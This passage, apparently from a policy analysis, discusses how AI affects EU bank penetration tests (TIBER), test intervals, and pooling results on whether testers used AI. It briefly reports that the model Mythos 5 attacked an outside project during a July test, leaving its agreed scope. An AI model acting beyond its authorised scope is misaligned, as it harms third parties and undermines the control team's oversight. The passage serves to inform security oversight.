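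The gap could widen if banks forbid testers to use AI on live systems while criminals use it freely. Banks have good reason to be cautious, because Mythos 5 attacked an outside project during a test in July, and an agent that left the agreed scope inside a bank could interrupt payments or damage data. The EU already requires the control team to manage such risks, so the team could limit an agent to reconnaissance or require a person to approve each action on a critical system. These limits would make the test safer, but they would also make it slower than a real AI attack, so testers should record them for the same reason they record leg-ups.

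A bank's result may also become outdated sooner than it used to. The ECB treats three years as the normal interval between tests because of their cost and the resources they take. A bank tested in April 2026, when a model first beat The Last Ones, might not be tested again until 2029. A model beat Zero Energy within eight months. Banks could run smaller exercises between full tests, for example to see whether their defenders can stop an attack that moves at machine speed.

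Authorities could learn a lot about AI attackers from the tests they already oversee if testers recorded whether they had used AI and whether they got in without a leg-up. This would take a fairly large number of tests. If testers got in without a leg-up at 10 of 20 banks when they used AI and at 5 of 20 when they didn't, the difference could easily be due to chance or to differences between the banks. No single country is likely to collect enough results quickly, but EU countries had completed more than 100 TIBER tests by 2023, and their common reporting rules would let authorities combine the figures.
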